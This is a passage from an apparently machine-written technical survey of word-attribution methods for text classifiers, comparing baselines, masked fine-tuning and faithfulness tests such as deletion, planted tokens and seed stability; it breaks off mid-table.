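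Drawing baselines from other examples creates a further difficulty for text because, unlike pixels in two pictures, words in the same position in two reviews have no particular relation to each other. If the baseline is "dull plot" and the input's second word is "film", the path turns "plot" into "film" only because both come second. Reviews of different lengths also need padding, which brings back the question of how the classifier treats [PAD].

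GradientSHAP is a common implementation of expected gradients that can add a little random noise to the input. In Enguehard's tests, it had lower comprehensiveness than the straight line in all nine combinations with either token. For example, for BERT on SST-2 with [MASK], it scored 0.219 and the straight line scored 0.345. In Sanyal and Ren's tests, it beat the straight line in three of the nine combinations, including BERT on IMDb, where it scored 0.190 and the straight line scored 0.107.

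Aghababaei and colleagues also found expected gradients among the worst methods. But it took only about a tenth as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps, so it probably computed far fewer gradients. Expected gradients needs more samples because it averages over baselines as well as positions on the path. A fairer comparison on text would compute the same number of gradients for both methods and draw the baselines from real sentences.

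### New baselines and paths from 2026

Most of the 2026 work on this problem concerns images, and two papers disagree about where to define "nothing". *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) defines it in the input, as a completely black image. Cui and Fan note that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for such an image, and they treat these as the reference point. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines "nothing" by the classifier's output instead. The method gradually changes the image until the predicted probabilities are nearly equal across classes, and adds up the gradients along the way.

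Martino and Tschiatschek tested their method only on six image classifiers. On text, it would avoid the choice between [PAD] and [MASK], but a neutral prediction doesn't mean that the text is empty. A review that praises the acting and condemns the plot might also get 0.5. The endpoint would still be a set of vectors that matches no words, so the second problem would remain.

In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average the scores over baselines that all lie on the straight line between the original baseline and the input. They prove that, if the baselines are spread evenly, this is equivalent to multiplying the gradient at each position α by α before integrating. Since α runs from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input, gradients near the original baseline count for little. If the gradients contain random noise, the variance of the scores falls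 to a third of its value under standard Integrated Gradients.

The weighting shrinks the scores as well as the noise. In a linear model, it halves every score but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 58% of its previous value, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the scores. For "great film" with a zero baseline, the two scores fall to 0.1131 and 0.0377, a total of 0.151 instead of 0.482, because the weighting favors the part of the path where the output has already flattened. Kamalov and colleagues tested the method only on three small mathematical functions with three inputs each.

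One of the image methods was also tested on text. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) split the difference between baseline and input into components using singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the largest patterns in a table of numbers. The path adds the largest components first. In a photograph, these tend to be broad shapes, with fine texture and noise coming later. The method did better than a straight path on three image datasets.

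They then tried it on 500 examples from each of two film-review datasets. Their measure, DiffID, is the area under the output curve when the test adds the top-scored features first, minus the area when it removes them first. Higher is better. An overlap setting ranges from 0, where the components arrive one after another, to 1, where they arrive all together, as on the straight line.

| Method | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BERT-base, SST-2 | BERT-base, IMDb | BERT-large, IMDb |
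|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × embedding | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.195 |
| Straight line | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.228 | 0.162 |
| Components, overlap 0.4 (the image setting) | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.155 | 0.171 |
| Components, overlap 0.9 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.223 | 0.164 |

The setting that worked for images made the results worse in three of the four cases, and the method did as well as the straight-line path only when its own path was nearly straight. Kim, Lee and colleagues explain that the largest components of a sentence's embeddings do not generally correspond to its broad meaning. For BERT-large on IMDb, the most accurate ranking by this measure came from a single gradient at the full text, with no path.

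## Can a classifier be trained so that missing words are normal input?

An ordinary text classifier learns to classify from complete texts, so that training doesn't determine what it should output when words are missing. We can train the classifier on texts with words removed instead of looking for a better replacement for the missing words. We can do this during fine-tuning, during the original training of a language model, or in a second model built only to produce explanations.

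### What goes wrong when the input is unfamiliar

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find the usual objection to erasure too weak. The objection is that we can't tell whether the output fell because the word mattered or because the altered text was unlike the training data. They argue that for a given trained classifier, replacing the word clearly caused the output to change, and that a classifier that treated the replacement as normal input would be a different classifier.

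Their own objection is that people expect a word's score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, and it may not. Suppose we train BERT to label single words using a sentiment dictionary, then explain its output by replacing the word with [MASK]. The dictionary has no entry for [MASK], so the output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. One training run might give [MASK] a 0.2 probability of being positive and another 0.8. If both give "superb" 0.95, its score, the drop in probability, is 0.75 in the first run and 0.15 in the second, although both classifiers learned the same thing about "superb". Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

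The argument matters less to someone who only wants to know how a deployed spam filter would treat an edited email. The filter's output may depend on the random seed used in training, but it still determines whether the email gets through.

### Training on masked copies

To measure how unfamiliar different replacements are, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SNLI and SST-2, with ten random seeds for each combination. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared accuracy across five removal methods: deleting the token, replacing it with the zero vector, replacing it with [MASK], blocking the model's attention to it, and averaging over words proposed by a masked language model.

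[MASK] and blocked attention did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. For BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than [MASK]. Averaging over proposed words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it is meant to keep texts realistic. Part of that gap may exist because the other four methods used a majority vote over ten random choices of which tokens to remove, and the ten versions together showed more of the text. Averaging was too slow for this, so it used only one choice.

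To make missing words normal input, counterfactual training adds a second copy of every example in a training batch. The copy has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement for those words then made almost no difference. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The largest loss was 1.5 points, on Evidence Inference, a dataset of texts about medical trials.

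Hase and colleagues defend keeping the label even when the missing words decided it. For example, "The film was [MASK] good" could come from a positive review or, if the hidden word is "not", a negative one. They argue that the best a classifier can do with such examples is predict how likely each label is given the words it can see, which is a sensible output for an incomplete text.

However, the masked copies keep at most half of the text, while leave-one-out removes a single token. The classifier still has to generalize to these nearly complete texts from complete texts and those with at least half missing.

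### Searching for the important words

Hase and colleagues then compared ways of choosing the important words, including a new one called parallel local search. It starts from ten random sets of tokens of the required size. At each step it usually swaps one token in a set for one outside it, and it keeps the new set if the deletion measure improves. It can run the model up to 1,000 times. Random search has the same limit, but it tries random sets and keeps the best one.

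This table gives comprehensiveness for BERT classifiers after counterfactual training.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BoolQ | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| FEVER | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| MultiRC | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Integrated gradients did worse than random search on every dataset, on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and with ordinary classifiers too. But both search methods directly optimize the measure that the table reports, and LIME also learns from texts with words removed. Integrated gradients were also at a disadvantage because their path started from [MASK], which the classifiers still hadn't seen during fine-tuning, since the extra training had used blocked attention. The results do show that these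 integrated gradients were a poor guide to which words to remove to lower the classifier's confidence.

On short SST-2 sentences, Hase and colleagues could check every possible set. Parallel local search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.4925, compared with 0.4926 for the true optimum. But the best set on this measure may not include everything the classifier used. They discuss a model that decides whether a string contains more 8s than 1s. A search for a small set that preserves the answer can return a single 8, even though the model counted every digit. They attribute this to the objective, not the search.

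Counterfactual training often made the scores worse. For random search on BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Hase and colleagues explain that when texts with missing words are unfamiliar to the classifier, it is easier to find words whose removal sends its confidence to zero, so the higher score was partly an artifact. The training may also have changed what the classifier relies on. It rewards the classifier for using other evidence when the obvious words are gone, so removing a few words should lower its confidence less. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

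### Masking at every rate

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar procedure called masked fine-tuning. It leaves half of each training batch unchanged. For each text in the other half:

1. Draw a masking rate at random between 0% and 100%.
2. Replace each token with [MASK] with that probability.
3. Train the classifier to predict the original label.

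Drawing the rate this way makes every number of masked tokens equally likely. For a 20-token review, each count from 0 to 20 has probability 1/21. Shapley values are also calculated by giving every coalition size equal weight when averaging a token's marginal contributions, so this training covers the mix of incomplete texts used in that calculation. Neither this paper nor the one by Hase and colleagues tested Shapley values, though.

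Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets, with five random seeds each, masking words in half of the training examples. On complete texts, these models did as well on average as ordinary ones. Masking words in every example reduced accuracy and often made training unstable. Even with half the examples masked, training sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic question-answering tasks, in up to three of five runs with the larger model. Masked fine-tuning also took about twice as many passes through the data as ordinary fine-tuning.

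A simple check is to mask every token in a text, which leaves only its length. A sensible classifier should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse, which is clear evidence that their outputs on masked text are erratic. Models with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level.

Texts that mask the most important words need a separate check, because random masking rarely produces them. If four words express the sentiment of a 20-token review, masked fine-tuning masks exactly those four in about one of every 100,000 masked copies. Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF, originally developed for images. It runs the model on randomly masked validation texts and records the range of values inside each layer. It measures how extreme the values are for a text masked according to an explanation, and combines these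 measurements into one p-value. With masked fine-tuning, the masked texts passed consistently, apart from a few datasets at 100% masking, while with ordinary fine-tuning they often failed. Passing means only that the test found nothing unusual, since no test of this kind can prove that an input is familiar.

### How the methods ranked afterwards

With these models, Madsen and colleagues could run a deletion test without retraining. They masked the top-scored 10% of tokens, recomputed the scores, masked another 10%, and continued until every token was masked. The table shows how many points lower performance was than with random masking, averaged over the whole process. A larger number means a better ranking. bAbI-2 is one of the two synthetic tasks. "Signed" rankings put the words that most support the label first, while "absolute" rankings ignore the sign.

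| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Beam search looks for the best order in which to mask the tokens, so it optimizes the test directly. On bAbI-2 it took almost 21 hours for the smaller model, compared with 39 minutes for leave-one-out and 10 minutes for integrated gradients.

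Madsen and colleagues conclude that erasure methods are consistently the most faithful because they use the masking the model was trained on. The SST-2 results fit this, but leave-one-out and integrated gradients are tied on bAbI-2. Keeping the sign of each word's score mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Some of that gain comes from pushing the model towards the opposite label, which ranking words by absolute score can do only by chance.

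Two features of the experiment favored leave-one-out. Integrated gradients used only 20 steps and started from a zero vector rather than [MASK], which these models had learned to handle. The scores were also recomputed after each round, which reduces leave-one-out's problem with redundant words. In "great, superb", masking "great" raises the next score for "superb" from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone reading a single heat-map would still see 0.1 for both.

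The experiment also can't show how much masked fine-tuning improved the explanations, because Madsen and colleagues didn't run the same test on ordinary models. They consider the test invalid when masked texts are unfamiliar to the model.

### A language model that has always seen [MASK]

Andreas Madsen also co-wrote *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, August 2026), which extends the idea to pretraining. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a text diffusion model with eight billion parameters. During training, it learns to predict a random share of the tokens, which are replaced with [MASK]. It generates text by starting from a block of 64 [MASK] tokens and filling them in one by one. The developers also masked the user's messages during instruction training, so that a prompt with hidden words would be normal input.

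They use this training to justify [MASK] as the baseline for integrated gradients. The scores explain the logit of an output token. The formula moves one input token's embedding from [MASK] to its real value in small steps. It doesn't specify what happens to the other tokens during these steps, although that affects what the scores mean.

If the other tokens stay fixed, each score equals, apart from numerical error, the logit with the token minus the logit with [MASK] in its place. This is leave-one-out, as with Enguehard's sequential method, and it matches the paper's general definition of input attribution. But masking each token directly would give the same scores much faster.

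If all the tokens move together, the scores are ordinary integrated gradients and add up to the change from a fully masked prompt. But they no longer predict the effect of masking one token, as one of the paper's conditions for a faithful attribution requires. For example, each word in "must see" might score 0.4, although masking either one lowers the output by 0.8.

In both cases the path still passes through blends of [MASK] and a real word, which never appeared in training. The paper also gives little evidence for the token scores. It illustrates them with one example, and its four interpretability metrics all measure the model's internal concepts, so they don't test whether [MASK] is a better baseline than a zero vector.

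### A second model for incomplete texts

Retraining isn't always possible, and Olsen and colleagues left this approach out of their main comparison because most predictive models can't handle missing features. An alternative is to leave the classifier f alone and train a surrogate, a second model g that reads masked texts and imitates f's outputs on the complete ones. *FastSHAP* (2021) uses such a surrogate as its default value function for Shapley values, and *FW-Shapley* (2025) still does the same. The surrogate minimizes

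average over texts x and random subsets S of KL(f(x) ‖ g(x with only S visible))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far g's class probabilities are from f's.

The surrogate must give the same output for all texts that look the same after masking, and the output with the lowest loss is the average of f's outputs over those texts. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a perfect surrogate therefore computes the conditional value function. This avoids generating plausible replacement words, but it has the conditional version's main drawback. In the "thumbs up" example, the surrogate outputs 1 for "[MASK] up" because f gave 1 to every such review. Leave-one-out on the surrogate therefore gives "thumbs" a score of zero, although it is the only word f uses.

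Hase and colleagues similarly object that separate evaluation models may not reflect the classifier that does the task. Training the classifier on masked texts avoids this mismatch, because people can deploy the model they explain. But the masked texts would also teach the classifier to use "up" whenever "thumbs" is hidden. A score of zero for "thumbs" would then correctly describe the effect of masking it in the new classifier, but it would not be reliable evidence about a classifier already deployed without this training.

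*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes that training with missing features teaches a model to treat the replacement value as missing. For text, this means that a word stood in this position but is hidden from the model. Given "the film was [MASK] good", a well-trained classifier therefore allows for the possibility that the hidden word is "not", which it would have no basis for doing if the word were deleted. A row of [MASK] tokens also reveals the text's length. If long reviews in the training data are mostly negative, the classifier should lean towards "negative" when given only a long row of [MASK] tokens, and the word scores will leave out this effect of length because it is already part of the baseline.

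## Which method finds the words a classifier really uses?

Different methods can give the same word very different scores. Bastings and colleagues ran four common methods on a film-review sentence that BERT had classified. The norm of the gradient gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient × embedding and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A reader couldn't use these scores to find out whether the classifier relied on particular names.

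Explanation methods often disagree in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or didn't know how to decide. Both samples are small, so these figures are rough.

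Krishna and colleagues measure disagreement by comparing the top k features of two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that appear in both, and rank agreement counts only those that also have the same position in both. If two heat-maps share three of their top five words but only one is in the same position, feature agreement is 0.6 and rank agreement is 0.2.

Disagreement between methods doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Leave-one-out and Shapley values scored "not bad" quite differently, and both results are correct by their own definitions. To test faithfulness, researchers need another way to tell which words the classifier used. Most of the tests below date from 2020 to 2024 and use networks of BERT's size or smaller. They are out of date for today's strongest language models, but they still apply to the small classifiers that many companies run.

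### Planting words that decide the label

The most direct approach is to build a classifier whose important words are known. Bastings and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Choose tokens that don't occur in the dataset, such as #0 and #1.
2. Insert them at random positions in randomly chosen texts, and give each text the label that the tokens dictate, whatever the rest of it says. Adding these texts makes the dataset 20% larger.
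3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain planted tokens. The first classifier should get almost everything right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Score the words for the first classifier and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

The experiments used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token decides the label. In "token in context", #0 or #1 decides the label only if a third planted token is also present. In "ordered pair", #0 followed by #1 means one label and the reverse order means the other. For the two-token shortcuts, one of the tokens was also added to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier couldn't rely on that token alone.

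The experiment covered short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The BERT and LSTM classifiers classified at least 99.7% of the planted texts correctly, compared with 50% for classifiers trained on the original data. Accuracy on unmodified texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The eight main configurations of integrated gradients combine two baselines (zero and [MASK]), two targets (logit and probability) and two numbers of steps (100 and 1,000). The table shows precision for BERT, the share of planted tokens that the method ranked at the very top. The last column averages the published figures over the three datasets and three shortcuts.

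| Method | SST-2, single token | IMDB, single token | IMDB, token in context | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero (all four configurations) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK], logit, 100 steps | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK], logit, 1,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK], probability, 100 steps | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
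| Integrated gradients, [MASK], probability, 1,000 steps | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples, [UNK] | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Norm of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The best configuration raises the average for integrated gradients from 0.43 to 0.66, still well below LIME and the plain gradient norm. The [PAD] baseline beat [MASK] for the single token in short reviews, but over all nine tests it averaged only 0.36 for the logit and 0.27 for the probability.

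With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients had the same precision, to two decimals, as a single gradient multiplied by the embedding in all four configurations. BERT rescales its input, which could explain this. If the path shrinks the word and position vectors together, rescaling undoes the shrinking, so the output stays the same along almost the whole path. The gradients at different points then differ only in size, so averaging them doesn't change how the words are ranked.

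The order of the methods reverses for the LSTM, where integrated gradients, computed on the logit with a zero baseline, averages 0.88, LIME 0.85 and the gradient norm 0.61. On the two-token shortcuts, the gradient norm usually found one of the LSTM's planted tokens and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

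Precision can hide how low a method ranks the token it misses. For BERT on IMDB with a token in context, a reader would have to check an average of 110 tokens in the integrated gradients ranking to find both planted tokens, even with [MASK] as the baseline and the logit as the output being explained. The average was 97 for LIME and 2 for the gradient norm.

The experiment left out Shapley values and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out would probably work poorly on about half the texts in a balanced dataset. If #1 makes the classifier predict "positive" and appears in an enthusiastic review, it duplicates the other words, as in "great, superb", so leave-one-out would give it almost no credit. Shapley values would still give it some. Bastings and colleagues also tested texts where the shortcut always contradicts the original label, and found similar results for the methods they included.

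A planted token that determines the label by itself is also unusually easy to find. Real classifiers weigh many words, and a classifier may behave differently on texts that contain a shortcut than on ordinary texts. The results also come from a single trained copy of each classifier, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Joining texts of different classes

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, test ordinary classifiers without planting anything. They join two or four texts into a "mosaic", half of them from a target class and half from other classes, using only texts that the classifier labels correctly. Evidence for the target class should then lie in the target-class texts, and evidence against it in the others. After dividing each text's scores by its length, and ignoring signs when adding up, they compute

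TextFocus = (positive scores in target texts + negative scores in other texts) / (all scores)

For example, suppose the target is "positive" and the mosaic joins "superb acting" with "dull plot". A method gives the four words scores of 0.6, −0.1, −0.4 and 0.1, in that order. The scores of "superb" and "dull" have the correct sign, and their absolute values add up to 1.0. The absolute values of all four scores add up to 1.2, so TextFocus is 1.0/1.2, or about 0.83.

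They applied six methods to DistilBERT classifiers. Integrated gradients, with [UNK] as the baseline, and LIME were the only two that did clearly better than chance:

| Dataset | Mosaics | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,746 | 0.918 | 0.902 |
| Emotion (tweets, six classes) | 1,202 | 0.943 | 0.845 |
| IMDB | 7,014 | 0.830 | 0.852 |

The other four methods scored about 0.5: the gradient, the gradient times the embedding, GradientSHAP, and DeepLIFT, which passes contribution scores back through the network layer by layer. As a check, Mariotti and colleagues ran integrated gradients on a network with random weights, and the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.51.

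*TextFocus* concludes that integrated gradients is the best method overall, although LIME did better on IMDB. The result for BERT was almost the opposite in the planted-token experiment, where the gradient norm was far ahead. This is partly because *TextFocus* averages the gradient over the embedding dimensions, which also did badly with planted tokens. Using the norm wouldn't have helped in *TextFocus*, because it is always positive. In a two-class task the classifier uses the words of both texts, so about half of the norm's total would fall in the text of the wrong class. To score well in *TextFocus*, a method has to tell evidence for a class from evidence against it, whereas with planted tokens it has to find the decisive word.

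*TextFocus* also can't check how a method divides credit among the words within a text. A method that gave all its credit to "the" in the positive text would get a perfect score. Some mosaics break the test's assumption, since a negative review may praise the acting. And four reviews joined together are unlike most of the inputs used to train a classifier on single reviews. GradientSHAP did poorly, but it is a gradient-based approximation, so its result is little evidence about Shapley values in general. Neither of these tests with known answers includes leave-one-out or Shapley values estimated from coalitions.

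### Deleting the highest-scored words

Deletion tests are more common because they work with any classifier. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's performance. A lower area means a better ranking. They trained five copies each of BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on three tasks. These are some of the results for BERT:

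| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Gradient × embedding, averaged | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| Gradient × embedding, L2 norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |

Leave-one-out and Shapley values did about as well as a random order on e-SNLI, slightly better than random on tweets and far worse on film reviews. The published e-SNLI figure for Shapley values matches the random one exactly, including its margin of 0.71, so it may be a copying error. The film reviews are weak evidence for any ranking, since the test set had only 199 of them and results varied a lot between the five copies. The study didn't include integrated gradients.

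Leave-one-out should have an advantage on a deletion test. It failed, possibly because it replaced each word with the value zero, while the test used a mask token. When Madsen and colleagues used [MASK] for both, on classifiers trained to read masked texts, leave-one-out was among the best methods. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the failure.

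Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are best overall, but they base this on an average of five measures. One is agreement with words that human annotators marked, which tests plausibility. Another is how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence. Shapley values, LIME and leave-one-out did best on that measure, as expected, since all three compute their scores from changes in that confidence. Which method is best overall therefore depends on how much weight a reader gives each property.

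### Retraining after each round of deletion

Pham and colleagues also used the "remove and retrain" test from image research, which involves training a new classifier on the masked dataset so that masked text is no longer unfamiliar. If the scores are faithful, the new classifier should do worse than one trained on texts with random words masked.

Redundant words can make this test misleading. Suppose a faithful method gives the highest score to "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it." After "great" is masked, a new classifier can learn to use "liked", so its accuracy stays high and the method looks unfaithful. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, solve this by recomputing the scores with the new classifier before masking the next 10% of words. On an artificial problem with 16 inputs, four of them informative but redundant,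 their recursive test matched the correct removal order, but the original test did not.

They summarize each method in one number:

faithfulness = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance with every token masked)

The score is 0% for a method that does as well as random masking and negative for one that does worse. They tested an LSTM and RoBERTa on eight datasets with five random seeds. Three of the datasets, called bAbI, contain artificial stories with questions. The table shows most of the results for RoBERTa:

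| Dataset | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 26.1% | 18.6% | 32.9% |
| IMDB | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| SNLI | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| Diabetes (medical records) | 57.9% | 53.4% | 26.1% |
| bAbI-1 | 64.2% | 52.1% | 48.2% |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8% | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

Integrated gradients ranked first on film reviews and sentence pairs and last on all three sets of stories. The type of network mattered just as much. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa and −13.9% for the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that people should test the methods on their own task and model. They also note that integrated gradients with 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient, and that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile. But they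 used only a zero baseline, which was a poor choice for BERT in the planted-token experiment.

The test can also underrate a method by leaking the label. The scores explain the correct label, so "bad" gets a high score in negative reviews and is masked there. It stays in the positive reviews where it happens to occur, and the next classifier can learn that "bad" means "positive". Madsen and colleagues saw performance rise slightly during masking on bAbI-3, probably for this reason. They argue that leakage never makes a method look more faithful than it is.

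SHAP was left out because the test requires scores for every text in the dataset after every round of training. Because the model is retrained, the test can show whether a method tends to work for RoBERTa on film reviews, but not whether a heat-map from one deployed classifier is right.

### Why a deletion test can favor one method

A deletion test has to replace the deleted words with something, and it can favor a method that uses the same replacement. Suppose replacing "superb" with [MASK] lowers a classifier's output by 0.30 and replacing "film" with [MASK] lowers it by 0.05. With [PAD], the drops are 0.15 and 0.20. Leave-one-out therefore ranks "superb" first when it uses [MASK] and "film" first when it uses [PAD]. If the test removes only the top-ranked word, the [MASK] ranking wins by 0.30 to 0.05 when the test uses [MASK], and the [PAD] ranking wins by 0.20 to 0.15 when the test uses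 [PAD].

The same applies, less directly, to the other two methods. KernelSHAP fits its scores to the classifier's outputs on texts in which the stand-in replaces many of the words, and a deletion test produces more texts of this kind. If the baseline for integrated gradients uses the same token as the test, completeness means that the scores add up to exactly the drop in the classifier's output when every word is replaced.

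The advantage may be visible in Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, highest-scored first, until the predicted label changed. KernelSHAP used the same token as its stand-in and integrated gradients used it as the baseline. They explained 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table shows the average share of tokens they had to replace for BERT, so lower is better:

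| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 22% | 10% |
| Integrated gradients (L2 norm) | 38% | 39% |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 50% | 46% |
| Random order | 61% | 58% |

KernelSHAP did best in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four networks. It could be the most faithful method, it could benefit from using the same stand-in for erased words as the test does, or both. Repeating the test with [MASK] or with plain deletion would help separate these explanations. *Double Trouble* did this for other methods and found that the best-scoring method changed.

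The way the embedding dimensions were combined also mattered. When Zafar and colleagues took the signed sum instead of the norm, integrated gradients needed 71% of the tokens on SST-2, which is worse than a random order. But the signed sum helped integrated gradients a lot on the classifiers trained with masked texts.

Zafar and colleagues then replaced the trained final layers of each classifier with random ones, which made its predictions meaningless. KernelSHAP still needed only 26% of the tokens on SST-2, compared with 49% for a random order. KernelSHAP may have correctly identified the words that mattered to the classifier, because a classifier with random final layers still responds to some words more than others, although Zafar and colleagues count the result as a failure. The result does show that a good deletion score is not evidence that the classifier has learned anything sensible.

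Planted tokens and joined texts avoid the circularity because researchers know the answer in advance and the test never removes a word. But planted tokens require a specially trained classifier and cover only the shortcuts that researchers think of, while joined texts can't distinguish between words in the same text. Training the special classifiers can take little computing time, as Bastings and colleagues used 35 hours of accelerator time for all their experiments.

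Retraining and masked fine-tuning solve only part of the problem. Both train the classifier on inputs containing [MASK], so that these inputs no longer distort the result by being unfamiliar. But leave-one-out with [MASK] still measures the same drop as a test that replaces words with [MASK], so it has an advantage over methods that use a different replacement.

### Whether scores survive a change of random seed

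Another test is whether a method gives similar scores for similar classifiers. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on the same data, starting from the same pretrained network. The two classifiers in a pair differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers, and training changed at most the last two layers of the pretrained part. For BERT on SST-2, the two classifiers agreed on 94% of the labels.

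They took the top 25% of tokens for each classifier and divided the number of tokens that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. For a 20-token review, each list contains five tokens, and if the lists share four, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Two random lists would score about 0.15. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations, for texts that both classifiers labelled the same way. The last column compares a trained classifier with the version whose final layers were random.

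| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients (L2 norm) | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

The gradient norm picks out almost the same words whether or not the final layers have been trained. It seems to reflect the pretrained network and the text more than the task, which is a reason for caution about its excellent results with planted tokens. KernelSHAP separates the trained classifier from the random one most clearly. Integrated gradients fall between the two, and their scores vary most from one trained classifier to the other. Some of KernelSHAP's variation probably comes from its sampling. It used roughly 2,000 coalitions per text, which was too few for a stable ranking in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

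Zafar and colleagues treat different scores for the two trained classifiers as a failure, citing implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function should get the same scores. But these classifiers agreed on the label for most of the test texts, which is a much weaker condition than computing the same function. Two equally accurate classifiers can rely on different words, and a faithful method should then give them different scores. The test is still useful for a company that retrains its classifier every month, because it shows how much of last month's explanations are likely to still apply. Stability alone is weak evidence that a method is faithful, since a method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable.

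Scoring whole sentences makes explanations more stable. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, either added up the token scores in each sentence or treated each sentence as one player in KernelSHAP. Sentence scores agreed more than token scores did between two trained classifiers, and less between a trained classifier and a random one. For BERT on IMDB, the top 25% of sentences for the trained and random classifiers did not overlap at all in almost half the reviews. KernelSHAP's sentence scores also varied less from run to run. People who saw highlighted sentences labelled the texts more accurately than people who saw highlighted words, and took no longer. That last result measures how helpful the explanations are to people, not whether they are faithful.

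### Comparisons from 2026

Two comparisons from 2026 still use small networks, and both are weaker evidence than the older studies. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, compared SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients on classifiers that separate real news from fake. The table shows the average drop in output as they removed the highest-scored words one by one, and how many words they had to remove to change the label:

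| Method | LSTM: average drop | LSTM: words to change label | Convolutional network: average drop | Convolutional network: words to change label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
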